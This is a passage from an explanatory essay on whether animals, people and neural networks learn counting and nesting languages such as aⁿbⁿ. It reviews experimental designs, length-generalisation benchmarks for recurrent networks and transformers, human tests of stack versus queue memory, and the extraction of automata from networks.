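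The redesign uses only two sounds, so subjects don't also have to sort many sounds into types. Subjects first hear correct strings with n equal to 2, 3, 5 or 6. They then get feedback on correct strings and on incorrect ones such as aaabb and aaaaabbbb. The test includes the new values n = 4 and n = 7. Since 4 lies between values used in training, a subject that has learned the rule should accept strings with n = 4 even if longer ones are too hard to remember.

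Zuidema tried the design on 54 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, as a five-minute computer game about aliens. They accepted aⁿbⁿ most often, strings with unequal numbers of a's and b's less often, and (ab)ⁿ least often. They accepted strings with n = 4 about as readily as the lengths they had heard before. But the 20 people who did worst during the feedback stage didn't distinguish equal from unequal numbers. Zuidema had too little data from each person to identify the rule that person used, and presents the result only as evidence that the design is workable.

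The design still has the same flaw as the starling experiment. In both training and testing, whenever the numbers of a's and b's are unequal, they differ by one, so the total is odd. A subject could therefore get every answer right by checking only that the a's come before the b's and that the total is even. Adding unequal strings with an even total, such as aabbbb or aaaaabbb, would fix this.

### What would settle the matter for one species

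A convincing experiment could use all 100 strings of one to ten a's followed by one to ten b's, only ten of which have equal numbers of each. The experimenter would reward animals for distinguishing equal from unequal numbers, but would keep some of the shorter strings and all the longest ones out of training and use them for testing. The experimenter would then repeat the test with new types of sound and fit possible rules, including mixtures of rules, to each animal's responses separately.

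An animal that reliably sorted all 100 strings could not be relying on order, the sounds at either end, even length or any remainder from division by a number below ten. A sceptic could still propose a finite-state automaton with a limit of ten, but it would have to compare numbers up to that limit.

Animals may not succeed on this scale, since Fitch and Friederici note that many vertebrates count exactly only up to four or five, but their errors would still help show how they judge the strings. If an animal confused nine with ten but not three with nine, it would be comparing quantities approximately. If it accepted two a's with four b's but rejected two with three, it would probably be checking whether the total length was even.

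To show that a species can't learn aⁿbⁿ, an experimenter would also need to train the same animals on finite-state rules, using the same sounds and string lengths. One such rule is that all the a's come before the b's and the total is even. If the animals learned those rules but repeatedly failed to learn that the numbers of a's and b's must be equal, under several kinds of training, the failure would be hard to attribute to hearing, attention or string length.

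## What tests on trained neural networks have shown

Trained networks are much easier to test than starlings because a tester can present a million strings, reset the network to the same state before each one, and train new copies from scratch to see whether the result repeats. The largest experiment of this kind used 20,910 networks, and its scores followed the Chomsky hierarchy fairly well for networks with a stack or a tape. But some of the failures in that experiment disappear with a different position encoding or output format, so a low score alone isn't enough to establish a limit of the architecture.

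### Early tests on counting languages

In 2001, Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that can use their memory as counters, on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. After each symbol, the network had to predict every symbol that could come next, including a marker for the end of the string. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) compares the results of several such tests. It reports that the LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 30 was correct up to n = 1,000, and that the one trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with n up to 40 was correct up to n = 500.

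Predicting the next symbol in aⁿbⁿ is a strict test because only one prediction is correct at each step after the first b. The network must predict another b until the number of b's equals the number of a's, and then the end marker. A network that does this correctly would reject the same run of a's followed by any other number of b's. Each test string therefore also covers the strings with unequal numbers of a's and b's that most of the animal experiments lacked.

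In 2018, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM up to n = 100, and it was reliable only up to about n = 256. The difference from Gers and Schmidhuber's results may come from the training, since Gers and Schmidhuber showed their networks every permitted next symbol, whereas Weiss and colleagues used only "accept" and "reject" labels.

Conclusions have also depended on the length of the test strings. One group trained LSTMs on strings of balanced brackets up to 50 symbols long, tested them on strings of up to 100, and concluded that they had learned the language. Another group tested longer strings and found mistakes before 1,000 symbols.

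### Fifteen tasks and five kinds of network

Delétang and colleagues replaced this mix of tests with a single design of 15 transduction tasks. Four need only finitely many states, four need a stack and seven are context-sensitive. Seven of the 15 have a single symbol as the answer, so the parity task, for example, is nearly the same as recognition.

"Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy" compared a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a transformer, and two RNNs with extra memory. The Stack-RNN can push to its stack, pop from it or leave it unchanged. The Tape-RNN can write on a tape and move along it. Each network trained on a million batches of 128 new strings, with lengths chosen at random from 1 to 40. The test strings had 41 to 500 symbols.

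A network's score is the percentage of output symbols it gets right, averaged over the test lengths. Delétang and colleagues trained each network from ten random starting points, called seeds, reported the best score, and counted 90 per cent or more as success. The table gives scores for six of the tasks.

| Task | Chance | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
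| Parity | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic with brackets, modulo 5 | 20 | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Duplicate a string | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Sort five kinds of symbol | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |

The results for the three networks in the RNN family match the hierarchy well. The RNN solved all four finite-state tasks and no others. The Stack-RNN solved those four and three of the four stack tasks. The Tape-RNN solved every task the Stack-RNN did, plus four of the seven context-sensitive tasks.

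A score just above chance can be misleading, because a network can reach it with a fixed amount of memory. A network that got 40 symbols of every reversed string right and guessed the rest would average 60.9 over lengths 41 to 500, the same as the LSTM. This doesn't show that the LSTM worked that way, but it could explain the score. The success threshold of 90 is also lenient, since a network could reach it with 50 wrong symbols in every answer of 500.

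### Results that break the pattern

Sorting is a context-sensitive task in this scheme, yet the LSTM solved it almost perfectly and the transformer passed the threshold. To sort five kinds of symbol, a network only has to count how many of each there are. The transformer could sort but not compute parity, which is the reverse of what the hierarchy predicts.

The Stack-RNN's score of 78.1 on sorting is also higher than expected from the network's level in the Chomsky hierarchy. The network can mix actions, such as partly pushing and partly leaving the stack alone, and Delétang and colleagues found that it used these mixtures to keep several counts on one stack. Another network, with a nondeterministic stack, scored 100 on finding a missing symbol in a duplicated string, even when they cut the stack down to a single cell. The name of a memory device is therefore not enough to determine what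 a network can do with it.

No network solved multiplication, square roots or equations with an unknown. The number of steps needed to multiply two numbers grows with the square of their length, but these networks take roughly a fixed number of steps per symbol. They may have failed for lack of computation time, which the Chomsky hierarchy doesn't measure.

The Tape-RNN also had help with duplication. One of its actions jumps along the tape by the length of the input, which can take it back to the start of the stored string. A network with an ordinary tape would have to learn to find the start. The Tape-RNN could also take extra computation steps, up to twice the length of the input, before answering. Its perfect score shows that a network can learn to use these actions well, but not that a tape alone is enough.

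Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that an architecture might solve a harder task, or fail an easier one, that they didn't try. They can't claim that a successful network works at every length, and when a network fails, other weights might still have worked. They found that some successful networks get slightly worse as strings get longer, and attribute this to small numerical errors that build up.

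### Best runs and average runs

Reporting the best score makes sense for testing whether training can ever find the right algorithm, but it gives little information about how often that happens. The Tape-RNN solved 11 of the 15 tasks by its best scores but only six by its average over seeds. Its average on binary addition was 74.3, although its best run was perfect. The LSTM's average on sorting was 79.4.

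The networks also had different numbers of training runs per task: 30 each for the RNN and LSTM, 150 for the transformer and 180 for the Tape-RNN. The last two had more runs because they had more settings to vary. The extra runs can't explain a perfect score on long strings, since guessing hundreds of symbols correctly by luck is practically impossible. But they make the transformer's failures more convincing, because its score of 52.0 on parity is the best of 150 runs.

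Delétang and colleagues used nearly a third of their 20,910 networks to test whether scale would help. They trained transformers with 5 to 25 layers for 100,000 to 10 million steps, and none scored above 52.0 on parity. They concluded that the hierarchy puts a hard limit on what scaling can achieve. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that more of the same training doesn't help, because all these transformers used the same position encoding and were trained only on strings of up to 40 symbols.

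Training on longer strings can help some networks generalise. The Stack-RNN learned to reverse strings of every tested length when its training strings had up to 40 symbols, but failed when they had fewer than ten. Delétang and colleagues suspect that it learned something like a lookup table from the shorter strings.

### Positions the network has never seen

Transformers need information about each symbol's position, and a string of 500 symbols has positions that never occur in strings of 40. Delétang and colleagues suggested that this was why their transformers failed. They found that the first layer's activity was similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150.

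Some of the same researchers then tested a remedy. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues number the symbols of each training string with random positions between 1 and 2,048, in increasing order. A string of three symbols might have positions 17, 902 and 1,640. Training therefore includes large position numbers, and the network has to rely on the order of the symbols. The table compares the best scores with ordinary and random positions on the same tasks and lengths as before.

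| Task | Ordinary positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Find the missing symbol in a duplicated string | 56.5 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 62.3 | 95.1 |
| Duplicate a string | 52.8 | 75.1 |
| Add binary numbers | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Arithmetic without brackets, modulo 5 | 24.2 | 28.1 |
| Parity | 51.9 | 52.6 |

The first two failures were therefore not limits of the transformer. Unfamiliar positions explain part of the failure on duplication and little of the failure on arithmetic. They can't explain the failure on parity, because the order of the symbols doesn't affect the answer, and transformers with no position information also scored 51.9. Parity is hard for transformers because changing any one symbol can reverse the answer.

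One drawback of random positions is that someone has to choose the largest position in advance. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) draw random real numbers instead of whole numbers and also report better results on longer inputs.

Larger networks have the same problem. Many language models use rotary encoding, which represents a position by rotating pairs of numbers at different speeds. Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, point out that the slowest rotations don't complete a single turn during training, so longer texts produce angles that didn't occur in training. They trained models with a billion parameters on passages of 4,096 tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With rotary encoding, perplexity was about 17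 towards the end of the training range and over 450 beyond position 8,000. When they replaced the slow rotations with values that stay within a fixed range, perplexity remained near 19.

The way a transformer produces its output also affects its score. In the main experiment, the transformer had to produce its whole answer at once. Delétang and colleagues also tested a version that writes one symbol at a time and reads back what it has written. Its score on duplicating strings rose from 52.8 to 100, probably because each symbol it writes is the same distance from the one it has to copy. However, its score on sorting fell from 91.9 to 40.4.

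This success at duplication seems to conflict with the C-RASP account, which correctly predicted that Huang and colleagues' transformers would fail to copy longer strings with repeated symbols. The successful network's position encoding, which represents the distance between symbols, may have helped.

### Accepting and rejecting strings

Butoi and colleagues repeated the comparison with recognition in place of transduction. They tested RNNs, LSTMs and transformers on 18 languages, including versions of 13 of the 15 tasks. In the addition version, the string contains an addition problem and an answer, and the network must accept the string if the answer is right. Each network learned from 10,000 labelled strings of up to 40 symbols and was tested on strings of up to 500.

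They also tried to separate what an architecture tends to learn from what it can learn. To test what it tends to learn, they used only short strings to decide when to stop training and reported average scores. To test what it can learn, they used strings of up to 80 symbols for that decision and reported the best score from 40 networks. The scores were higher in the second test, but the ranking of the architectures hardly changed.

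| Language | Transformer: average | RNN: average | LSTM: average | Transformer: best | RNN: best | LSTM: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 56 | 71 | 90 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| First and last symbols match | 99 | 60 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| (ab)ⁿ | 72 | 97 | 97 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Mirror strings with a marked middle | 64 | 70 | 74 | 87 | 95 | 95 |
| Copied strings with a marked middle | 63 | 76 | 69 | 86 | 95 | 95 |

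Parity remained hard for transformers, so this failure doesn't depend on whether the task is recognition or transduction. Other results changed a lot. In Delétang and colleagues' experiment, RNNs always learned to tell whether the first and last symbols match, while transformers averaged 67.7% accuracy. In Butoi and colleagues' experiment, transformers did much better than RNNs on this problem. Butoi and colleagues' RNNs also had several layers and a different activation function, so the change of task isn't the only possible reason.

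The best RNNs and LSTMs scored 95 per cent on mirror strings, but a network could score at least about 92 per cent without comparing any symbols, by checking only whether the marker is in the middle. Such a network would accept every correct string and reject nearly all the random ones. A quarter of the test consists of incorrect strings made by editing correct ones, and at most about a third of these keep the marker in the middle. On these languages, only a perfect score is good evidence that a network has learned the rule, and no network achieved one.

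Results also differed between two versions of a task about moving around a circle of five positions. The best RNNs and LSTMs had perfect accuracy in Delétang and colleagues' version, where the network reports the final position. In the recognition version, where the string ends with a claimed final position, all three architectures reached only 93 per cent because they accepted strings that had the right format but the wrong final digit.

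The failure of Butoi and colleagues' transformers on (ab)ⁿ is more surprising, because Yang and colleagues' transformers generalised well on that language. The failure must therefore come from the training or the set-up. Yang and colleagues' transformers had no position information and learned from the automaton's state after every symbol, while Butoi and colleagues' had sinusoidal position encodings and made most of their mistakes on strings one or two edits away from a correct one.

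Adding prediction tasks to training didn't reliably help. Butoi and colleagues trained some networks to predict the next symbol, or the set of permitted next symbols, as well as to accept or reject strings. Predicting the permitted set was crucial for RNNs learning whether a string's first and last symbols match, but across all the languages, training on "accept" and "reject" labels alone most often gave the best results.

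### What the training objective rewards

Training usually minimises error on the examples, but the correct rule doesn't always give the lowest error. Suppose a network learns to predict aⁿbⁿ from 500 strings, the longest of which has n = 22. It can lower its error slightly by learning that there are never more than 22 a's, although that limit is an accident of the sample.

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) instead trained networks to minimise description length, the number of bits in the network plus the number in the encoded data. Storing an accidental limit increases this total. Ordinary training can't minimise the total because the total doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so they used an evolutionary search that alters networks at random and keeps the better ones. The resulting networks were small enough to understand, and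 the researchers proved that some of them, including those for aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, are correct for strings of any length.

This answers the sceptic's objection for these particular networks, because the conclusion is proved from their weights. The proof holds only if the arithmetic is exact, as does any claim that a recurrent network can count without limit.

The 2023 benchmark used very small samples to compare this method with ordinary training. After training on 100 strings of aⁿbⁿ, with n up to 20, a description-length network with one hidden unit made no mistakes on the next 10,000 strings. The researchers stopped checking at n = 35,000. LSTMs trained on up to 1,000 strings soon made mistakes on strings longer than those they had seen.

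The LSTM also passed on the next 10,000 strings when the benchmark used a slightly looser standard, allowing 0.5 per cent of the predictable symbols to be wrong. But once n reaches 200, a network can meet that standard without counting. If it always predicts another b, its only mistake in each string is on the end marker, which is then no more than 0.5 per cent of the predictable symbols.

Description-length training isn't a general solution yet, since in the benchmark it failed on aⁿbⁿcⁿ and on balanced strings of two kinds of brackets. Lan and colleagues attribute these failures to the search, which sometimes misses networks that people can build by hand and that have a shorter total description than the ones it finds.

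There is direct evidence that LSTMs fail to learn aⁿbⁿ because of the training objective. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which LSTMs trained with two standard penalties on large weights failed to learn the language, although a perfect setting of the weights existed. Of the objectives tested, only description length had its minimum at the correct solution, so a better search would not have helped with the others.

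### Recurrent networks that can run in parallel

The RNN and LSTM tested in 2022 solved parity easily, but many of the faster, linear recurrent networks that replaced them could not. Grazzi and colleagues fixed this by allowing the factors that multiply the network's state to be negative.

Later tests found the same pattern on other finite-state tasks. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) tested networks that mix the numbers in their state within small groups. With negative factors, these networks solved parity. They also solved arithmetic without brackets, which other linear designs had struggled with. Arithmetic with brackets remained difficult, as we would expect from a network whose memory can't grow with the depth of the brackets.

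Limited memory also makes recall harder. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that linear recurrent networks are better than transformers at tracking a changing state, but worse at tasks that require recalling many details from the input. A transformer can access every earlier symbol, whereas a recurrent network has to store whatever it needs in a state of fixed size.

### Transformers that repeat their layers

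*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) found that ordinary transformers did no better than chance on parity and addition when test strings were at least five symbols longer than those in training. One response is to let computation grow with the string's length. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can update a running answer on each pass, much as a recurrent network does at each symbol.

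In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), the number of passes through the network depends on the length of the problem. These networks generalised better than ordinary transformers on every task in the study, including parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. This suggests that fixed depth causes much of the transformer's difficulty with parity. However, the passes have to happen one after another, which loses some of the parallel computation that made transformers attractive.

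*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that evaluates nested expressions. On each pass, the network finds the most deeply nested brackets and replaces each pair and its contents with the value of the contents. The version for logical formulas has only 280 adjustable parameters. After training on expressions one or two levels deep, it evaluated deeper ones without error. The same design scored 100 per cent on modular arithmetic.

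However, much of the solution is built into the design. The position encoding adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket, which gives the network the depth of every symbol. The input must also have brackets around every operation, whereas Delétang and colleagues' expressions included cases such as 4 − 3 · (−2), where the network has to do the multiplication first without brackets to mark this. The new result shows that a looped transformer can handle nesting when it has a suitable way to measure depth, but it doesn't solve the 2022 task.

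### The fifteen tasks in 2026

In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (November 2026), He and Wu reran the 15 tasks with a much stricter standard. They trained three copies of each network on strings of up to 40 symbols and counted a task as solved only if the average score on lengths 41 to 500 was at least 99 per cent.

Nineteen of the LSTM runs and nineteen of the transformer runs learned their training lengths. Twelve of those LSTM runs generalised, all on finite-state tasks, but none of the transformer runs did. The transformers used rotary position encodings or none, which had already done badly in 2022 and 2023, so the result is little evidence about transformers with random position encodings. The LSTM had earlier succeeded at sorting but fails under the new standard, as we might expect from its average score.

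He and Wu's own network solved nine tasks. It has a learned controller and a set of hand-built clocks, which are counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps. The controller can move a clock and retrieve what it recorded when the clock last showed the same time, but it has no direct access to the time. To reverse a string, the controller moves a clock forward with each symbol it reads and backward with each symbol it writes.

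Because the controller has no access to the time, He and Wu could replace the clocks with larger ones after training. Networks trained on strings of at most five symbols then reversed a string of a million symbols without a mistake. This is the behaviour Akhlaghpour's standard requires: the same program handles larger problems when given more memory.

He and Wu also found networks that behave as the sceptic describes. When the training sums had at most ten symbols, the network learned a rule that matched addition on those sums but not on longer ones. With sums of up to 20 symbols, the errors almost disappeared. Across six tasks, all 72 networks trained on short strings fitted strings of the lengths they were trained on. For each task, He and Wu calculated how long strings must be for the correct procedure to encounter every situation that can arise. None of the 21 networks trained only on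 shorter strings generalised.

Another of their experiments used tests on short strings to predict failures on long ones. They told some networks how many steps had passed, then changed that number without changing the input strings, which were 31 to 40 symbols long. On arithmetic without brackets, this changed 33 to 55 per cent of the answers, and these networks scored only 29 to 67 per cent at length 500. Networks for reversing and duplicating strings almost never changed their answers, and they scored 100 per cent at length 500. A tester who can alter a network's internal inputs could use this method to find some fragile rules without presenting long strings.

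Transformers can now do some of the tasks they failed in 2022. With random positions, they can reverse longer strings and find the missing symbol, and they can duplicate strings when they write one symbol at a time. Ordinary transformers still fail on parity and modular arithmetic, and LSTMs still fail on the tasks that need a stack or a tape. None of the five original networks could solve equations, multiply or take square roots, and neither could He and Wu's.

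For multiplication, at least, the obstacle seems to be too few computation steps. He and Wu wrote a multiplication program by hand and ran it on their clocks. With about n²/2 extra steps for an input of n symbols, the program was exact up to length 100, the longest they report. Without the extra steps, it scored no more than 52 per cent.

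## Whether behaviour reveals the memory a system uses

A device can recognise aⁿbⁿ with a counter, a stack or a tape, and the accepted strings are the same in each case, so even a complete list of the strings a subject accepts would not show which kind of memory it uses. Response times and mistakes give some evidence, and researchers can also examine a neural network's memory directly. Adults in a 2025 experiment seemed to produce nested sequences without a stack, and transformers can work out an automaton's final state without stepping through the earlier states.

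### Several memories for one language

For aⁿbⁿ, a counter and a stack are almost the same, because a stack that holds only one kind of token records only how many there are. Delétang and colleagues define counter machines in both ways, with counters or with such stacks. A tape allows other methods. Fitch and Friederici describe a Turing machine that writes down the number of a's and then compares it with the number of b's. Another machine could move back and forth along the tape, crossing off one a and one b at a time until none are left.

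The crossing-off machine is much slower. For n a's and n b's, it makes n round trips of about 2n steps each, or about 2n² steps, while a counter needs only 2n. When n = 100, that is about 20,000 steps compared with 200. An observer could tell the two apart by timing them, provided the observer knew roughly how long a step took and the counter had no deliberate delays built in.

Timing is more useful when a pattern suits one kind of memory and not another. Suppose each A has its own B. In nested sequences such as A₁A₂A₃B₃B₂B₁, the B's come in the reverse order of the A's, as they would from a stack. In crossed sequences such as A₁A₂A₃B₁B₂B₃, they come in the same order, which suits a queue, where the first item in is the first out. The Chomsky hierarchy puts nested pairs at the context-free level and crossed pairs one level higher. If people used a stack to remember sequences, they should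 find nested ones easier.

### Crossed pairs are often easier for people

The best-known evidence against this comes from Dutch and German. When several verbs come together at the end of a clause, German nests them with their nouns and Dutch crosses them. In 1986, Bach, Brown and Marslen-Wilson asked speakers of each language to rate how easy such sentences were to understand. Dutch speakers found the crossed sentences easier than German speakers found the nested ones, but only when there were three noun-verb pairs. The two groups spoke different languages, so something other than word order could have caused the difference.

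Artificial sequences avoid that problem. *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey, 2025) reviews several studies that used them. Most found that nested sequences were harder, and the rest found no difference.

One of these studies is less clear-cut than that suggests. In *Implicit Acquisition of Grammars With Crossed and Nested Non-Adjacent Dependencies* (2012), Uddén, Ingvar and colleagues showed 39 students letter strings over about two weeks without telling them that the strings followed a rule. Each F was paired with an L and each D with a P, and the pairs were crossed for one group and nested for the other. In the tests, the students said which new strings they liked. Between the first test and the last, the crossed group improved more on strings with three pairs. But the nested group had already shown signs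 of learning during the first test, which left it less room to improve, and by the end the two groups did about equally well.

The students' mistakes gave some evidence that they were using a stack. In crossed strings, they were worse at noticing a wrong letter in the first B position than in the later ones. A stack would explain this, because it has to move A₃ and A₂ out of the way to reach A₁, which leaves A₂ and A₃ in the right order. In nested strings the position made no difference, which is also what we would expect from a stack. However, the experiment used only two kinds of pair, so half of the eight possible openings, such as FDF, read the same backwards and need the same ending under either rule. Those strings can't show whether a person was nesting or crossing.

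Showing a whole string at once can also let people judge it by its symmetry. Ferrigno and colleagues report a later experiment in which people did this with nested strings. Once the experimenters removed that cue, people could no longer reject wrong strings of either kind.

### Timing a stack and a queue

Ferrigno and colleagues had people produce the sequences instead, which let them time each step. They asked 100 adults to click blue and red shapes on a screen, starting with the blue ones. Each blue shape had a red partner of the same shape. Half the participants had to click the red shapes in the reverse of the blue order, which makes a nested sequence, and half in the same order, which makes a crossed one. They had to work out the rule from feedback.

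Suppose someone has clicked blue shapes 1, 2 and 3. If they store these on a stack, 3 is on top. For a nested sequence, they remove 3, then 2, then 1, handling one item before each red click. For a crossed sequence, they must first move 3 and 2 to a second stack to reach 1, but after that each item is on top when they need it.

Items leave a queue from the front, starting with shape 1, which is the order a crossed sequence needs. For a nested sequence, the person has to go through 1 and 2 to reach 3, then start again and go through 1 to reach 2, and then take 1. The table shows how many items the person handles before each red click.

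| Memory | Sequence | First red click | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | Nested | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stack | Crossed | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Queue | Nested | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Queue | Crossed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If people use a queue, they should speed up through the second half of a nested sequence. Psychologists have found the same pattern when people repeat a list backwards.

Participants learned two sequences of four shapes and then were given new ones. At each length they had five trials without feedback, in which the program accepted any order, and then practised with feedback before moving to the next length. The table gives the percentage of completely correct sequences in the trials without feedback.

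| Test | Blue first, then guessing | Nested | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes, new combination | 50 | 77 | 91 |
| Four new shapes | 50 | 79 | 86 |
| Six new shapes | 17 | 44 | 76 |
| Eight new shapes | 4 | 55 | 72 |

Many people in the nested group had learned a rule that worked only for four shapes, such as making the first and last shapes match. When they first saw six shapes, they produced a fully crossed order 16 per cent of the time. People in the crossed group produced a nested order less than 1 per cent of the time. People seem to try crossing first when they don't know the rule.

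The response times are consistent with a queue. Ferrigno and colleagues analysed only correct sequences and excluded the pause before the first red click, because people might also have used it to prepare for the second half. With six shapes, each click in a nested sequence was about 137 milliseconds faster than the one before, compared with about 36 milliseconds in a crossed sequence. With eight shapes, the differences were about 186 and 82 milliseconds.

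People also sped up in crossed sequences, where a queue would give a steady pace, so something else must have made later clicks quicker. We therefore need to compare the two groups. People given nested sequences sped up more, by an extra 100 milliseconds per click with six shapes and 103 with eight. We would expect this if going through one item in a queue takes about a tenth of a second, because each click in a nested sequence requires one step fewer than the last, whatever the sequence's length.

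### How well the queue model fits

Ferrigno and colleagues then built a statistical model of each memory. In both models, a person may be using the right rule, using only the rule that blue comes before red, or not paying attention. Each operation on the memory takes time and may swap or lose an item. The researchers fitted both models to each person's clicks and their timing during the practice trials, including the mistakes.

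Ferrigno and colleagues compared the models by AIC, a standard score that is lower for a better fit. For nested sequences, the queue model's total AIC was 2,250 lower than the stack model's. For crossed sequences, the stack model's was 791 lower. They call this a slightly better fit, but both models have the same number of adjustable parameters, and a difference of ten is usually considered strong evidence.

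The explanation for the stack's better fit is reasonable. The pause before the first red click grew with the number of shapes, as a stack predicts for crossed sequences. But the pause before the first blue click grew too, which neither model predicts, so people were probably looking over the shapes. This also casts doubt on part of the queue's better fit, because a queue predicts a growing pause before the first red click in nested sequences, and looking time could produce the same pause. Adding looking time to both models and fitting them again would settle this. The speeding-up over later clicks is the better evidence for a queue because it doesn't depend on that pause.

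The queue model also let the researchers separate errors caused by using the wrong rule from memory slips. Wrong-rule errors occurred at a rate of 12 per cent in the nested group and 6 per cent in the crossed group. Memory slips were clearly more common in the nested group only with eight shapes, at 12 per cent compared with 8 per cent in the crossed group.

None of this places people on the Chomsky hierarchy. A finite-state automaton with an unbounded queue can do anything a Turing machine can, if it is allowed to keep taking items from the front of the queue and putting them back at the end. The experiment also stopped at four pairs, and Ferrigno and colleagues accept that participants could have learned a rule that works only up to four pairs. They think this unlikely, because people would have had to adopt that limit before seeing a sequence with four pairs.

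The result may not apply to ordinary speech either. People in this task probably followed a rule they could state, but speakers usually can't state the rules of their language. Ferrigno and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding clauses between a verb and its noun made people less accurate at retrieving the noun, but no slower. If they had been searching through a queue, the extra clauses would have slowed them down.

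### Looking inside recurrent networks

Researchers can record every number in a network's memory while it runs. Delétang and colleagues did this for a recurrent network that had learned parity. They reduced its hidden state from 256 numbers to two and plotted the results, which formed four clusters. An automaton for parity needs only two states, so the network was storing information the task didn't require.

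It isn't clear what the network was keeping track of. Delétang and colleagues label the clusters by the answer so far and the latest symbol, but they also say that the network tracks whether the number of 0s is odd or even. These are different four-state automata. Feeding the network a long run of 0s would tell them apart, because the first automaton would stay in one state after the first 0, while the second would change state at every 0. Testing only the network's answers couldn't tell them apart, because both automata answer correctly on every string.

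They also recorded what the Stack-RNN did with its stack. On parity, it never pushed anything. When reversing a string, it pushed every symbol until the input ended and then popped them. For arithmetic with brackets, it pushed its running result at each opening bracket and popped it at the closing one. These are the methods a programmer would choose. The parity result also shows that a network can have a stack without using it, so its design doesn't determine what memory it uses.

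Inspecting a network can also explain its failures. One of their transformers did better than chance, but not well, at following moves around a circle of five positions. Its first layer computed the proportion of moves of each kind, but the task required the number of each. On strings of 20 moves, the final layer's values formed five clusters, one for each position. On longer strings, the clusters drifted together until the network could no longer distinguish them.

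### Extracting an automaton

If a network behaves like a finite-state automaton, we might try to write that automaton down. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) did so with Angluin's algorithm in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They answered the algorithm's membership queries by running the network, but needed another way to find counterexamples to each proposed automaton.

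Their solution is to divide the possible values of the network's hidden state into regions and treat each region as one state of a rough automaton. They then compare this automaton with the one that Angluin's algorithm has proposed. If the two automata classify a string differently, the researchers run the network on it. Either the proposed automaton is wrong, in which case the string is a counterexample, or the regions are too coarse and they split one. The process stops when the two automata agree or time runs out.

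Every counterexample found this way is genuine, so the extracted automaton never has states that the network's behaviour doesn't require. But both automata can differ from the network in the same way, so Weiss and colleagues checked their results against the networks on 1,000 random strings at each of several lengths, up to 1,000 symbols. For one type of network trained on random ten-state automata, average agreement was at least 99.8 per cent at every length, and most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states.

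Random strings are a weak check for some languages, as they are when testing a system directly. They almost never contain deeply nested brackets that balance, for example. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on balanced brackets, nested up to 11 deep and mixed with ordinary letters. When they searched for counterexamples by random sampling, the extracted automata handled brackets only two or three deep. Using the networks' hidden states to find counterexamples raised this to eight. The automata extracted this way agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training strings, even though some of those strings had deeper brackets.

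Each counterexample raised the depth of the proposed automaton by one, much as Gold's learner keeps raising its guess at the cap on aⁿbⁿ. This method always extracts a finite-state automaton, so getting one is not evidence that the network has a fixed limit.

The search also found mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. One of the bracket networks accepted an unbalanced string, although it had made no errors on more than 44,000 training strings. Another network was trained to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search soon found that it wrongly accepted "25.net", while 400 seconds of random sampling found no mistakes.

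### Transformers that skip the intermediate states

A recurrent network can follow an automaton one state at a time. A transformer with 12 layers can't do that for a string of 100 symbols, because it has too few layers to take the steps in order. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how such a transformer can still get the right answer.

A transformer can track the state of a finite-state automaton by combining the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combining the pairs, as parallel circuits do. Liu and colleagues proved that this works for any finite-state automaton if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the string's length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. For example, suppose a walker moves left and right along a row of cells with a wall at each end. An automaton would update the walker's position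 at every move, but a transformer can find the last time the walker was at a wall and add up the moves since then. This takes two layers however long the row is.

They trained transformers to predict the state of each of 19 automata after every symbol in strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 per cent accurate. In a network trained on the walker task, some attention patterns picked out the latest visit to each wall, as in their proof, though they don't claim that the whole network works that way.

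The shortcuts gave correct answers for ordinary strings but failed in ways that a step-by-step method would not. For parity, Liu and colleagues suspected that the transformer counted the 1s and had memorised whether each total was odd or even. Such a network would fail on totals that were missing from its training data. Random strings of 100 symbols rarely contain more than 65 1s, so a string of the same length with 80 would be unfamiliar. When the researchers changed the proportion of 1s, the transformers' accuracy fell, while an LSTM made no mistakes.

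This behavioural test revealed something about the mechanism because the researchers had a specific mechanism in mind and chose strings on which it would fail. They also trained transformers to write down each state before working out the next and to attend mainly to recent symbols. These networks followed the automaton step by step and remained accurate on longer strings.

### Two mechanisms from the same training

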